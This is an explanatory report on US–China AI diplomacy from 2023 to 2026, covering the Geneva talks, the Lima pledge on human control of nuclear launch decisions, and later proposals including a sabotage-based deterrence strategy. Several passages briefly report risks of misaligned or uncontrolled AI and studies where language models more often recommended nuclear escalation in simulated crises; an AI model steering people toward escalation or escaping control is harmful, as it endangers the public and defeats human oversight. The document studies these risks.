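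In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024), Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao observed that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI had worked in foreign policy or the military, which can narrow a discussion to geopolitics. They wanted more scientists and companies to take part, partly because they doubted that diplomacy could keep up with the technology.

### Chinese scholars on early talks

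In *Navigating the Complex World of AI* (January 2024), Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that nobody could yet reliably assess AI's risks and benefits, and that no country could risk falling behind. In Li's view, governments therefore put the benefits first and were less willing to accept binding rules than they had been on climate change or cybercrime. Li expected other countries to put little pressure on Washington and Beijing to cooperate. Li also argued that waiting would not make agreement easier, because AI would spread through open-source work by scientists in many countries, and agreements between governments would then cover less of it.

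Yet Li supported the dialogue. He thought some breakthroughs might come suddenly and surprise every regulator, and he wanted the two countries to concentrate on those strategic risks, which he believed export controls could not remove. He in effect accepted part of the timing argument, that delay makes control harder, but he saw the early period as a bad time to obtain binding limits. His position gives governments a reason to talk but a much weaker reason to expect a treaty.

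Sun Chenghao and Liu Yuan of Tsinghua urged both governments to settle the structure, agenda and negotiators for talks promptly, because relations had improved since the San Francisco summit. In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Sun and Liu (2024) suggested beginning with terminology, each side's policies, training of experts and global governance. They doubted that the nuclear model suits AI, because they saw nuclear technology as mainly a security issue and carbon emissions as mainly a development issue, but AI as strongly both. They expected American technology controls to make cooperation difficult and did not expect Washington to reverse them soon.

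Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who took part in the Beijing meeting, went further in March, saying that the risk of losing control of AI gave countries "obvious common interests" and could be the basis for global rules. He compared this to civil aviation safety, according to AI Safety in China. Aviation safety demands less than arms control, because countries share rules without giving up aircraft, but Xue also called for a ban on military uses of AI. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI discussed similar prospects in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which introduces them as arguing that international coordination is "quite possible".

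Chinese writers objected most often to the chip controls. After the Geneva talks, some experts told the state-run Global Times (2024) that the United States had to abandon technological protectionism. None of the scholars cited here argued that China should refuse to talk until it caught up, the explanation American officials had given for Beijing's attitude to nuclear arms control.

### What reached the Geneva agenda

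The official agenda was modest. The White House announced that the two governments would discuss how each understood the risks of advanced AI and sought to address them. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that officials had ruled out "any particular deliverables". Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) reported that the two sides would also discuss what they meant by "risk" and "safety", describe their domestic rules, and compare their views on international governance.

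This is close to what Sun and Liu proposed in February, and to Sheehan's advice to exchange practices before seeking agreements. Officials may not have read either, since two governments that had never held such talks would probably begin with definitions anyway, and American officials had wanted to discuss risk since the Woodside summit.

The White House announcement left out the more specific proposals, including data sharing, labels for AI-generated media, red lines, registration of training runs and a hotline. The announced agenda also omitted export controls, which was part of what Webster and Hass had wanted, but the Chinese delegation raised them in Geneva anyway. American officials had told reporters that they would repeat their own concerns about Beijing's use of AI.

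Military AI was probably not meant to be a main subject of the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American participants from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese participants came mostly from the ministries for foreign affairs, science, industry and economic planning, and from the internet regulator. The statement names neither country's defence ministry.

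The proposal that got furthest was for a statement affirming human control over nuclear decisions. Webster, Hass and Sheehan all recommended one early in 2024, but on Sullivan's later account, American officials were already pursuing it by then. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts may have helped prepare for it earlier, though Hass and Kahl don't say when those experts reached their understanding. The two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, and the presidents affirmed human control over nuclear decisions that November.

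## The Geneva talks and the Lima pledge of 2024

The talks Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president. In Lima six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge was the closest the two governments came to a shared rule on AI in those years, though some later descriptions overstate its scope.

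### The meeting in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese delegation. The Japan Times (2024) reported that each side had roughly nine officials in the room.

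Before the Geneva talks, American officials told reporters that they expected to discuss "the full range of risks", but they ruled out technical collaboration and joint research on frontier AI. American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to TechCentral. One official said that China's use of AI often undermined American and allied security, and that the talks would let Washington raise this directly. Another hoped to learn whether there were any rules that every country could accept.

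The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions, as China-US Focus noted in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), and neither government announced a date for another. Some attendees remember it as a failure. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center recalls that the Americans "took the mandate seriously" while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", though he found them professional and courteous.

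High hopes seem inconsistent with a briefing that had ruled out any results, but the Americans may have hoped for a serious conversation about risk rather than an agreement. Center was also speaking in September 2026, just before another summit, and warning Americans not to expect much from Beijing. His account is valuable because he was there, but it gives only one side.

Sullivan agrees that the meeting produced no significant results, but credits the two sides with identifying critical areas of risk that needed further work. He does not name the areas, and neither government listed any at the time. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published by Singapore's RSIS a week after the meeting, argues that the talks were valuable as a precedent, because both governments had set low expectations and relations had been tense for months.

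### Two readouts of one meeting

The White House published the American readout. Yang's department published the Chinese one on its WeChat account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side |
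| Mandate | The presidents saw a need for government experts to address the risks of advanced AI | The presidents reached an "important consensus" in San Francisco, with no details |
| Aim for the technology | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems that benefit developing and developed countries | Beneficial, safe and fair technology that puts people first |
| International rules | More work towards a global consensus on safe systems | A leading role for the United Nations, and widely accepted standards |
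| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on China over AI |
| Common ground | The two sides exchanged views on their approaches | Both recognised opportunities and risks, and would carry out the San Francisco consensus |
| Further contact | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | China was willing to communicate more with other countries, including the United States |

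The complaints took up most of the press coverage. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported them side by side, as two governments rebuking each other the day after they had met. The American readout gives no example of misuse. China complained about a specific policy, which American officials had already said they would not discuss changing.

After the Woodside summit in November 2023, the Chinese foreign ministry described the planned talks without linking AI to danger. In its May 2024 readout, it wrote that both sides recognised the technology's risks. Chinese officials had already acknowledged those risks elsewhere, but the ministry had not included them in its accounts of AI diplomacy with Washington.

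Only the Chinese text mentions the United Nations. According to the English version in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. This is a stronger claim than a leading role because it would make two-party talks like those in Geneva secondary. The United States had built several smaller partnerships on AI, but it had also led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution on safe AI earlier that year. China then proposed its own resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and each government co-sponsored the other's. The UN was therefore one place where the two could cooperate in 2024, on non-binding resolutions.

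Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, but The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. If that is right, the two delegations agreed at the talks on roughly what their presidents would say in November, and one or both governments preferred not to publish it yet.

### What the delegations could discuss

Several American analysts blame the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that Washington sent technical experts to talk in detail about the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also call the meeting a mismatch and advise both countries to pair senior officials with real technical experts next time.

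The official lists name six Chinese bodies that took part in the Geneva talks. Two of them, the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission Office, dealt mainly with foreign policy. The other four dealt with science, industry, economic planning and the internet, so the lists include more Chinese than American agencies that handle AI at home. The lists do not show what the individual officials knew or who spoke most.

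The choice of chairs probably mattered more. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, while Yang was responsible for relations with the United States as a whole, so his remit covered the chip controls as much as the risks of AI. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* attributes this difference to how each country is governed. It argues that Beijing saw the talks as being first about relations with Washington and only then about AI, and that party leaders consider such talks too important to leave to technical experts or company executives. Better-matched delegations would have had a better conversation, but Beijing had chosen a diplomat to lead because it wanted to discuss the wider relationship.

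The two sides also had few rules to compare. In the United States, separate agencies regulated AI in their own sectors, and Biden's government probably lacked the authority to regulate private use of AI more broadly, so Chinese officials had reason to question what it could promise on behalf of companies. China's binding national rules dealt largely with content and required chatbots to follow the Communist Party's positions, which gave American officials little to learn about safety.

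Washington refused from the start to discuss its technology controls or joint research. Without the defence ministries, there was little scope for detailed talks about military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander nonetheless write that the meeting focused on military applications. That is hard to reconcile with the two readouts, though the reported exchange about a computer starting a nuclear war may explain their claim.

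The United States was also unwilling to offer the bargain most likely to interest Beijing. Singer reports that in 2024 it rejected "chips for safety", which would have loosened controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. He thinks the United States should keep rejecting the idea. Without such a trade, the Chinese officials had little to gain from treating extreme risks as urgent. According to Project Syndicate, many Chinese experts saw the American approach as disingenuous, or as a way to lock China into second place. They saw the risks as distant and the controls as already hurting Chinese companies.

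Two scholars quoted in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made this case in political terms. Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University said the Americans tended to weaponise AI to keep their advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought the officials' remarks before the meeting showed that American hardliners would not change. The comments are partisan, but they bear on Center's claim that only one side took the mandate seriously. The Americans, too, had told reporters that they would use the meeting to raise grievances.

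It is also unclear how far the Chinese officials believed what they said. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubts China's claims to be uninterested in human-level AI and ignorant of the risks, noting that Chinese technologists follow American research closely. If he is right, Beijing may have been bargaining when it called the risks abstract, but Sullivan thinks the Chinese did find them remote. The difference matters to American negotiators because more evidence about the risks might persuade an official who doubts them but not one who is holding out for chips.

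### The American request on nuclear weapons

On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, the United States publicly invited China and Russia to commit to letting only humans decide to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, said that Washington had made a clear commitment to this. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, according to Fox News. Britain and France had made the same commitment. According to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, Dean called it an extremely important norm that would be "very welcome in a P5 context", meaning among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

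China's growing arsenal gave the request more weight. RSIS, which urged the two countries to make human control their next topic, cited an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021. The United States had 3,708. An official declined to tell reporters whether Washington would prioritize the nuclear issue in Geneva.

The request was harder for Beijing to accept than it looks, mainly because of Russia. Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, according to Sullivan, so a Chinese promise to the United States would reveal a difference between China and Russia. A statement by all five powers, which Dean had suggested, would have spared China that embarrassment, but Russia could have blocked it.

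In September 2024, China declined to join a text from an international conference in Seoul that called for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed since then, he replied that he could not speak for China's decisions. Perhaps Beijing preferred a statement between equals to one drafted at another country's conference, or objected to other parts of the Seoul text.

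### What the presidents promised in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. DW reported that it was their last meeting while Biden was in office. According to the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

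The nuclear sentence comes between two vaguer ones and is the only one of the three that refers to a particular decision a machine must not make. In the sentence before it, the presidents affirm the need to address AI risks, improve safety and promote "AI for good for all". In the sentence after it, they stress the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

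The pledge applies to the leader's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It leaves each government free to use AI in the steps before that decision, when sensors detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether the warning is real, and advisers prepare options.

Early warning may be the most dangerous of these gaps. A leader who orders a launch because software mistook something harmless for a missile still meets the pledge's requirement of human control. Boris Yeltsin remained in command throughout the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, when Russia's early-warning system mistook a research rocket for a possible missile. War on the Rocks warns that AI can distort or invent intelligence, and reports that a false, AI-generated report nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran.

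The pledge also permits AI to advise. A program that ranks a leader's options could steer a frightened government towards escalation even if a human makes the decision. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The pledge does not define human control or specify when the human must decide. A government that switched on an automatic retaliation system in peacetime could claim that a person had already made the decision.

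The sentence about prudence covers conventional weapons but forbids nothing. The reported ban on autonomous drones, which had caused excitement before Woodside, did not reappear in Lima. One practical reason is that, as Project Syndicate points out, no president will approve every use of a drone. Two countries that wanted to limit drones would therefore also have to understand how each other's armed forces would apply the rule, whereas a nuclear promise concerns very few people at the top of each government.

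The pledge has no verification measures, sets no duration and does not oblige either government to consult the other. Its published wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would cover most of the command chain, including warning systems.

Sullivan presented the Lima pledge as nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control, according to the White House transcript *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He told reporters that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers ways of avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Arms control also includes agreed limits on how weapons are used, so a binding promise never to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon could qualify. The pledge is a political statement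 that neither side can check, so it is closer to a confidence-building measure.

### A cheap promise that was hard to obtain

Sullivan has since treated the pledge as evidence that talks work. He told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a breaking of the seal" and showed that the two countries could do something on AI. In his article, he anticipates the objection that no reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons, and answers that with the Chinese government there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

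MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two countries gave up nothing, because neither made its policy depend on the other's and each would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons for its own reasons. The presidents' officials had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Sullivan's remarks in Lima partly support this argument. Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not believe there was any imminent risk of a government handing its nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing in either field.

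These positions are compatible if military and diplomatic concessions are considered separately. The pledge did not require either army to give up a weapon or system it is known to have wanted. It may still have hurt Beijing's relations with Moscow, and it required Chinese officials to accept an American proposal of the kind they usually distrust. The evidence for this comes mainly from Sullivan, who negotiated the pledge and has reason to value it, but China's refusal in Seoul two months earlier suggests that its reluctance was real.

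The pledge is a poor test of the timing argument. Washington and Beijing agreed to it before either had announced any plan to automate a nuclear launch, but it is hard to imagine either being much less willing to make the same promise in 2034.

Uses of AI that armed forces already wanted in 2024, such as intelligence analysis, decision support and autonomous drones, are a better test of the claim that early talks make limits easy. On these uses, early talks produced one sentence about prudence. The contrast fits CNAS's point about military value better than it fits that claim.

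Success on nuclear launch decisions is also weak evidence of whether the two governments could limit frontier models. Sullivan's five reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons include the difficulty of verification, threats from misaligned AI, and deep uncertainty about how far AI's abilities will go. The Lima pledge avoided all of these problems except verification, which the presidents left unsolved. It concerned two governments and a decision that only governments make, and it did not depend on any forecast about AI.

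Kissinger and Allison had worried about the pace of talks, and the two governments needed more than a year to agree on one short sentence that changed neither country's known policy. An agreement on testing models or counting chips would involve far more detail and far more conflict between the two countries' interests.

It is uncertain how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the Lima pledge. By Sullivan's account, negotiations on the pledge had begun before the delegations met in Geneva, and he describes the meeting and the pledge as separate achievements. In Lima, however, he connected the pledge with the decision at Woodside to work together on AI risk. The Geneva exchange about accidental nuclear war may have shown each side that the other would accept such a pledge, but none of the participants quoted here has said so.

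### The second round that did not happen

Both governments said in August 2024 that they wanted to meet again. Sullivan spent 14 hours in talks in Beijing that month and told reporters on 29 August that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, was firmer, stating that the two sides had agreed to arrange a second round and a video call between military theatre commanders. Lim (2024), in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, also reported that they had agreed to a second round.

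The military half of that arrangement went ahead, and in Lima the presidents welcomed the renewed contacts between theatre commanders and called for them to continue. They also praised the "candid and constructive dialogue on AI", but the American readout gives no date for another meeting, and none took place before Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

No participant quoted here has explained outright why. Part of the reason is time, since officials took six months to arrange Geneva after the presidents agreed to it, and at that pace a meeting agreed in late August 2024 would have taken place at the end of February 2025. But a one-day meeting does not have to take that long to arrange, and the commanders' call shows that the two governments could move faster when they wanted to.

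AI does not seem to have been a top American priority. When a Chinese reporter in Beijing asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve by January, he named stable relations, progress on illegal drugs, and military communications that Biden could pass on to his successor. He said there were other issues too, but did not mention AI. The disappointing Geneva talks may have made AI less of a priority for the White House, though Sullivan was still pursuing another round three months after them.

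Beijing had its own reasons to wait. According to Sullivan, its leaders felt little urgency. The two sides agreed to meet again only ten weeks before an American election, and Chinese officials who thought the risks distant would have had little reason to hurry into talks with an administration that might soon leave office. The Americans had also shown no sign of putting export controls on the agenda, and Xi was still objecting to the controls in Lima.

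The change of government then ended the talks. Asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI pledge, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." He told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but found their attitude to AI "far more laissez-faire" and saw little interest. This report has only Sullivan's account of that conversation, and he was describing his opponents. However, RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

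The dialogue was easy to drop because it had no permanent office and no regular messages to send, unlike the nuclear risk reduction centres. Each new meeting depended on officials in both capitals deciding to arrange it.

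## The calls and their opponents in 2025

American and Chinese officials held no dialogue on AI in 2025. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, from the Geneva meeting of May 2024 to the Beijing summit of May 2026. Calls for an agreement continued, but most differed from Kissinger and Allison's. Eric Schmidt, who had written with Kissinger since 2019, and two co-authors now argued that fear of sabotage would restrain governments without lengthy negotiations.

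### Why official talks stopped

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff had run it, and no agency with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had a stake in keeping it going. The State Department post that Seth Center had held also disappeared in the transition. The channel had few results to justify it, and Sandia National Laboratories judged its outcomes modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

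Staffing explains why the talks lapsed, but not why nobody restarted them. The US AI Safety Institute, which knew more than any other civilian agency about testing frontier models, survived the transition as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the administration had experts to send if it had wanted to discuss safety with Beijing. In July 2025 the White House told the center to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results.

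In the introduction to its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, quoted by Asia Times, the White House said that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race. This analogy suggests a different policy from Kissinger and Allison's nuclear analogy, because a space race has a winner, while both sides can lose a nuclear arms race.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) devotes one of its three parts to diplomacy and security. It directs American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, deny adversaries advanced chips, and press allies to adopt American export controls, with secondary tariffs if necessary. It also tells them not to rely solely on treaty bodies to spread those controls. The plan does not include talks with Beijing among these measures. In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, Tech Policy Press thought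 the administration was more annoyed by "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct than by China's influence over them.

Two passages nevertheless support parts of the case for talks. In the first, the White House expected the risks in American frontier models to be a preview of what foreign adversaries would have "in the near future". This implies that an American lead in dangerous capabilities will not last long, which is close to the premise of the timing argument, but the White House concluded only that the government should test American models early. In the second, it told officials to explore location verification on advanced chips, to make sure that the chips were not in countries of concern. An agreement to declare computing power would need much the same technology.

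Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In the Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi lists AI among the areas with "good potential" for joint work, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and says he wants the responsible departments to strengthen their dialogue. But the readout does not include AI in what the presidents agreed, which was to cooperate more on the economy, trade and energy and to keep meeting. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), covers tariffs, fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and disputes over chip companies, and does not mention AI.

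In 2023 and 2024 Washington had been the side asking for AI talks. At Busan only the Chinese government reported any interest, and its one phrase on the subject was too general to show what Xi wanted. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. He attributed this to the belief that the AI race was winner-takes-all.

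Unofficial dialogue continued. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held twelve rounds since October 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The article contrasts the dialogue with cooperation on climate change, which depended on national leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

### New versions of the call

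Kissinger finished his last book, *Genesis*, shortly before his death. He wrote it with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and it came out in late 2024. *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025) describes two of the book's proposals. One is a supranational body that could license the facilities where AI is produced, refine datasets and regulate operations. The other is a protocol under which the United States and China would jointly manage AI's dangers.

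The protocol resembles what Kissinger and Allison wanted in 2023, but the supranational body goes further. They had rejected a global authority and suggested only an inspection agency like the IAEA. A licensing body could refuse permission to a state, which is closer to the American plan of 1946. Reiss reports that *Genesis* gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right, whereas the 2023 essay suggested five years.

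Reiss, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, admired the book but doubted that either proposal would work. He asked how the body would punish violators, and whether it would have to share AI's benefits with governments that wanted to use the technology to suppress dissent. He also doubted that other countries would accept a subordinate position forever, even if Washington and Beijing reached a deal. The same objection applies to the Nonproliferation Treaty, yet it has lasted for more than half a century. However, most of the countries that renounced nuclear weapons under that treaty had none, while many of them already use AI.

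In September 2025 Mundie and the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had questioned Kissinger at MIT in 2019 about regulating AI, made a proposal with a different motive. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman worried about trade as well as catastrophe. He argued that once AI is in cars, pacemakers and artificial hips, every product will raise the fear that led Trump in 2020 to demand the sale of TikTok, a Chinese-owned app that collects data on its users. Without some framework of trust, he argued, China would sell Americans nothing but soy sauce and buy nothing but soybeans from them.

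Mundie's remedy is a "trust adjudicator", a referee that the two countries would install in every AI system they build. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before a system acts, the referee evaluates the action, whether a person or the machine initiated it.
2. It first applies written laws, such as those against theft, murder and fraud. Neither country has to adopt the other's.
3. Where there is no written law, it applies widely shared moral beliefs, such as honesty and respect for human life.
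4. The system carries out the action only if it passes.

Mundie thinks only AI can do this job, because human institutions are too slow. As a small test of the moral part, he and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries. Friedman says only that the results showed promise. To build the full system, Washington and Beijing would set up three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, modeled on the US–Soviet nuclear talks. Countries that wanted to trade with the resulting "zone of trusted AI" would have to adopt its rules.

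The promise of trade gives governments a reason to join, which the 2023 essay did not offer. The referee is harder to defend because it is software that its owner could change after an inspection, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model could probably remove it. It is also poorly suited to armed forces, since domestic laws against murder and theft do not usually stop a state from attacking a foreign enemy. The proposal might help with products such as artificial hips and cars, but it would do little about the weapons that Kissinger and Allison feared. Friedman concedes that the idea may be impossible.

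Scientists preferred prohibitions, and in September 2025, 10 Nobel laureates and more than 200 other prominent people signed a letter, released at the United Nations, calling for "an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines". But such calls had lost support among people who might have been expected to back them. The interviewer in NonZero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* asked David Krueger, an AI researcher who had signed the letter, why so few AI safety researchers talked about international regulation and why so many sounded like China hawks. Krueger recalled that five or ten years earlier everyone had agreed that international cooperation was needed.

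At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation. The accompanying *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention such an organisation and keeps the United Nations as the "main channel". It supports sharing information about safety risks, preparing for emergencies, and creating platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. These measures overlap with American proposals for comparing tests and reporting incidents. But the plan sets no limits on any capability and does not mention military AI. Its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is probably a complaint about the American chip controls.

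Just Security noted that the Chinese plan names no other country, whereas the American one is openly directed against China. The Chinese proposal is also aimed mainly at a different audience. China and Zambia chair a group of eighty countries and UN entities that promotes cooperation on building AI capacity, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A new organisation could extend China's influence without any agreement with Washington. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expected China to gain influence in international organisations as the Trump administration dismissed global governance, but thought those organisations might matter less. He argued that neither country could deal with AI's risks alone.

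### Sabotage as a substitute for treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) drew a different lesson from the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a country about to build it threatens its rivals, because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and may endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished. Because every government knows this, none should dare to try building superintelligence.

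"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper published in March 2025, argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals deters states from seeking dominance in AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The paper argues that defence is impractical because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long.

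They argue that this standoff already exists and stabilises relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because without verification each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint to come from a shared vulnerability, with agreements following, which reverses the order in Kissinger and Allison's timing argument. The missile ceilings of 1972 fit the Hendrycks order better, because by then each superpower could destroy the other. The 1963 test ban fits Kissinger and Allison's order, because the two superpowers signed it before that stalemate was complete.

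Nuclear history gives less support to the idea that rivals will sabotage a threatening project. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by building its own bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They could reply that cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to hide, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Even so, deterrence requires each government to believe that the other will act, and neither has shown this.

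The strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose would also need a good deal of diplomacy. The two governments would have to understand which actions count as escalation, and might formally agree not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They would also need inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs a consumer service. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, and do not want the standoff to last for decades. They therefore differ from Kissinger and Allison mainly about what should come first.

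*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence and cooperation more promising than a race, but it identifies two weaknesses in deterrence. Sabotage would probably slow progress without permanently stopping it. And if companies could protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security against theft, which most governments want for other reasons, would then make war more likely.

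The 2025 proposals differ most in how they would hold governments to an agreement and how soon they think one is needed.

| Proposal | When governments must act | What would hold them to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Before they build AI into their security systems | Left open |
| *Genesis*, as Reiss describes it | Within a decade at most | A licensing body, with its powers of punishment unclear |
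| Mundie's referee, as Friedman describes it | Now, before AI spreads through everyday products | Loss of trade |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | No deadline | Nothing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No deadline for a treaty, since the threat already applies | Fear of sabotage |

### The case against talking early

Opponents of early talks fear that Beijing would use them to win relief from export controls. The Los Angeles Times observed in May 2026 that China had claimed to be behind in other negotiations and secured larger concessions. Washington now believes that the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization, and its cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration, disadvantaged American companies. Some people at the AI company Anthropic, which favours diplomacy, had a similar worry about AI.

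Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, gave the newspaper some grounds for this fear. He said China had fallen behind because its companies lacked computing power, not because of a strategic choice, and that some heads of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. A government in that position has much to gain from talks that loosen the controls or slow the United States. Remler did not oppose diplomacy, but he wanted Washington to approach it with clear expectations and its own interests in mind.

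MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by limiting the talks to an exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate, and by leaving out open-source policy and access to American models. The record so far partly supports them. Chinese officials complained about the controls in Geneva and won no concession there. At Busan, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but that was part of a trade bargain in which China suspended its new controls on rare earths. Beijing could therefore win some relief without AI talks. Evidence can settle this objection over time, because an American decision to loosen chip controls in return for promises about AI would be hard to hide.

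The objection is stronger against limits than against talks. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the United States was concentrating on human-level AI while China concentrated on using AI across its economy. If so, a cap on the largest training runs would constrain American companies far more than Chinese ones. Matt Sheehan reported that many Americans suspect China's stated focus is a "fake out" for a hidden programme, though most insiders think it is genuine. Evidence about how Chinese companies use their chips would help test this suspicion, but it might miss a secret programme.

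Another objection is that nobody can check promises about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call an unverified treaty "toothless". In September 2026, senior US officials still doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Sullivan accepts that AI will be harder to check than missiles, but argues that work on AI equivalents of nuclear verification and testing rules should start immediately because the nuclear rules took years to devise.

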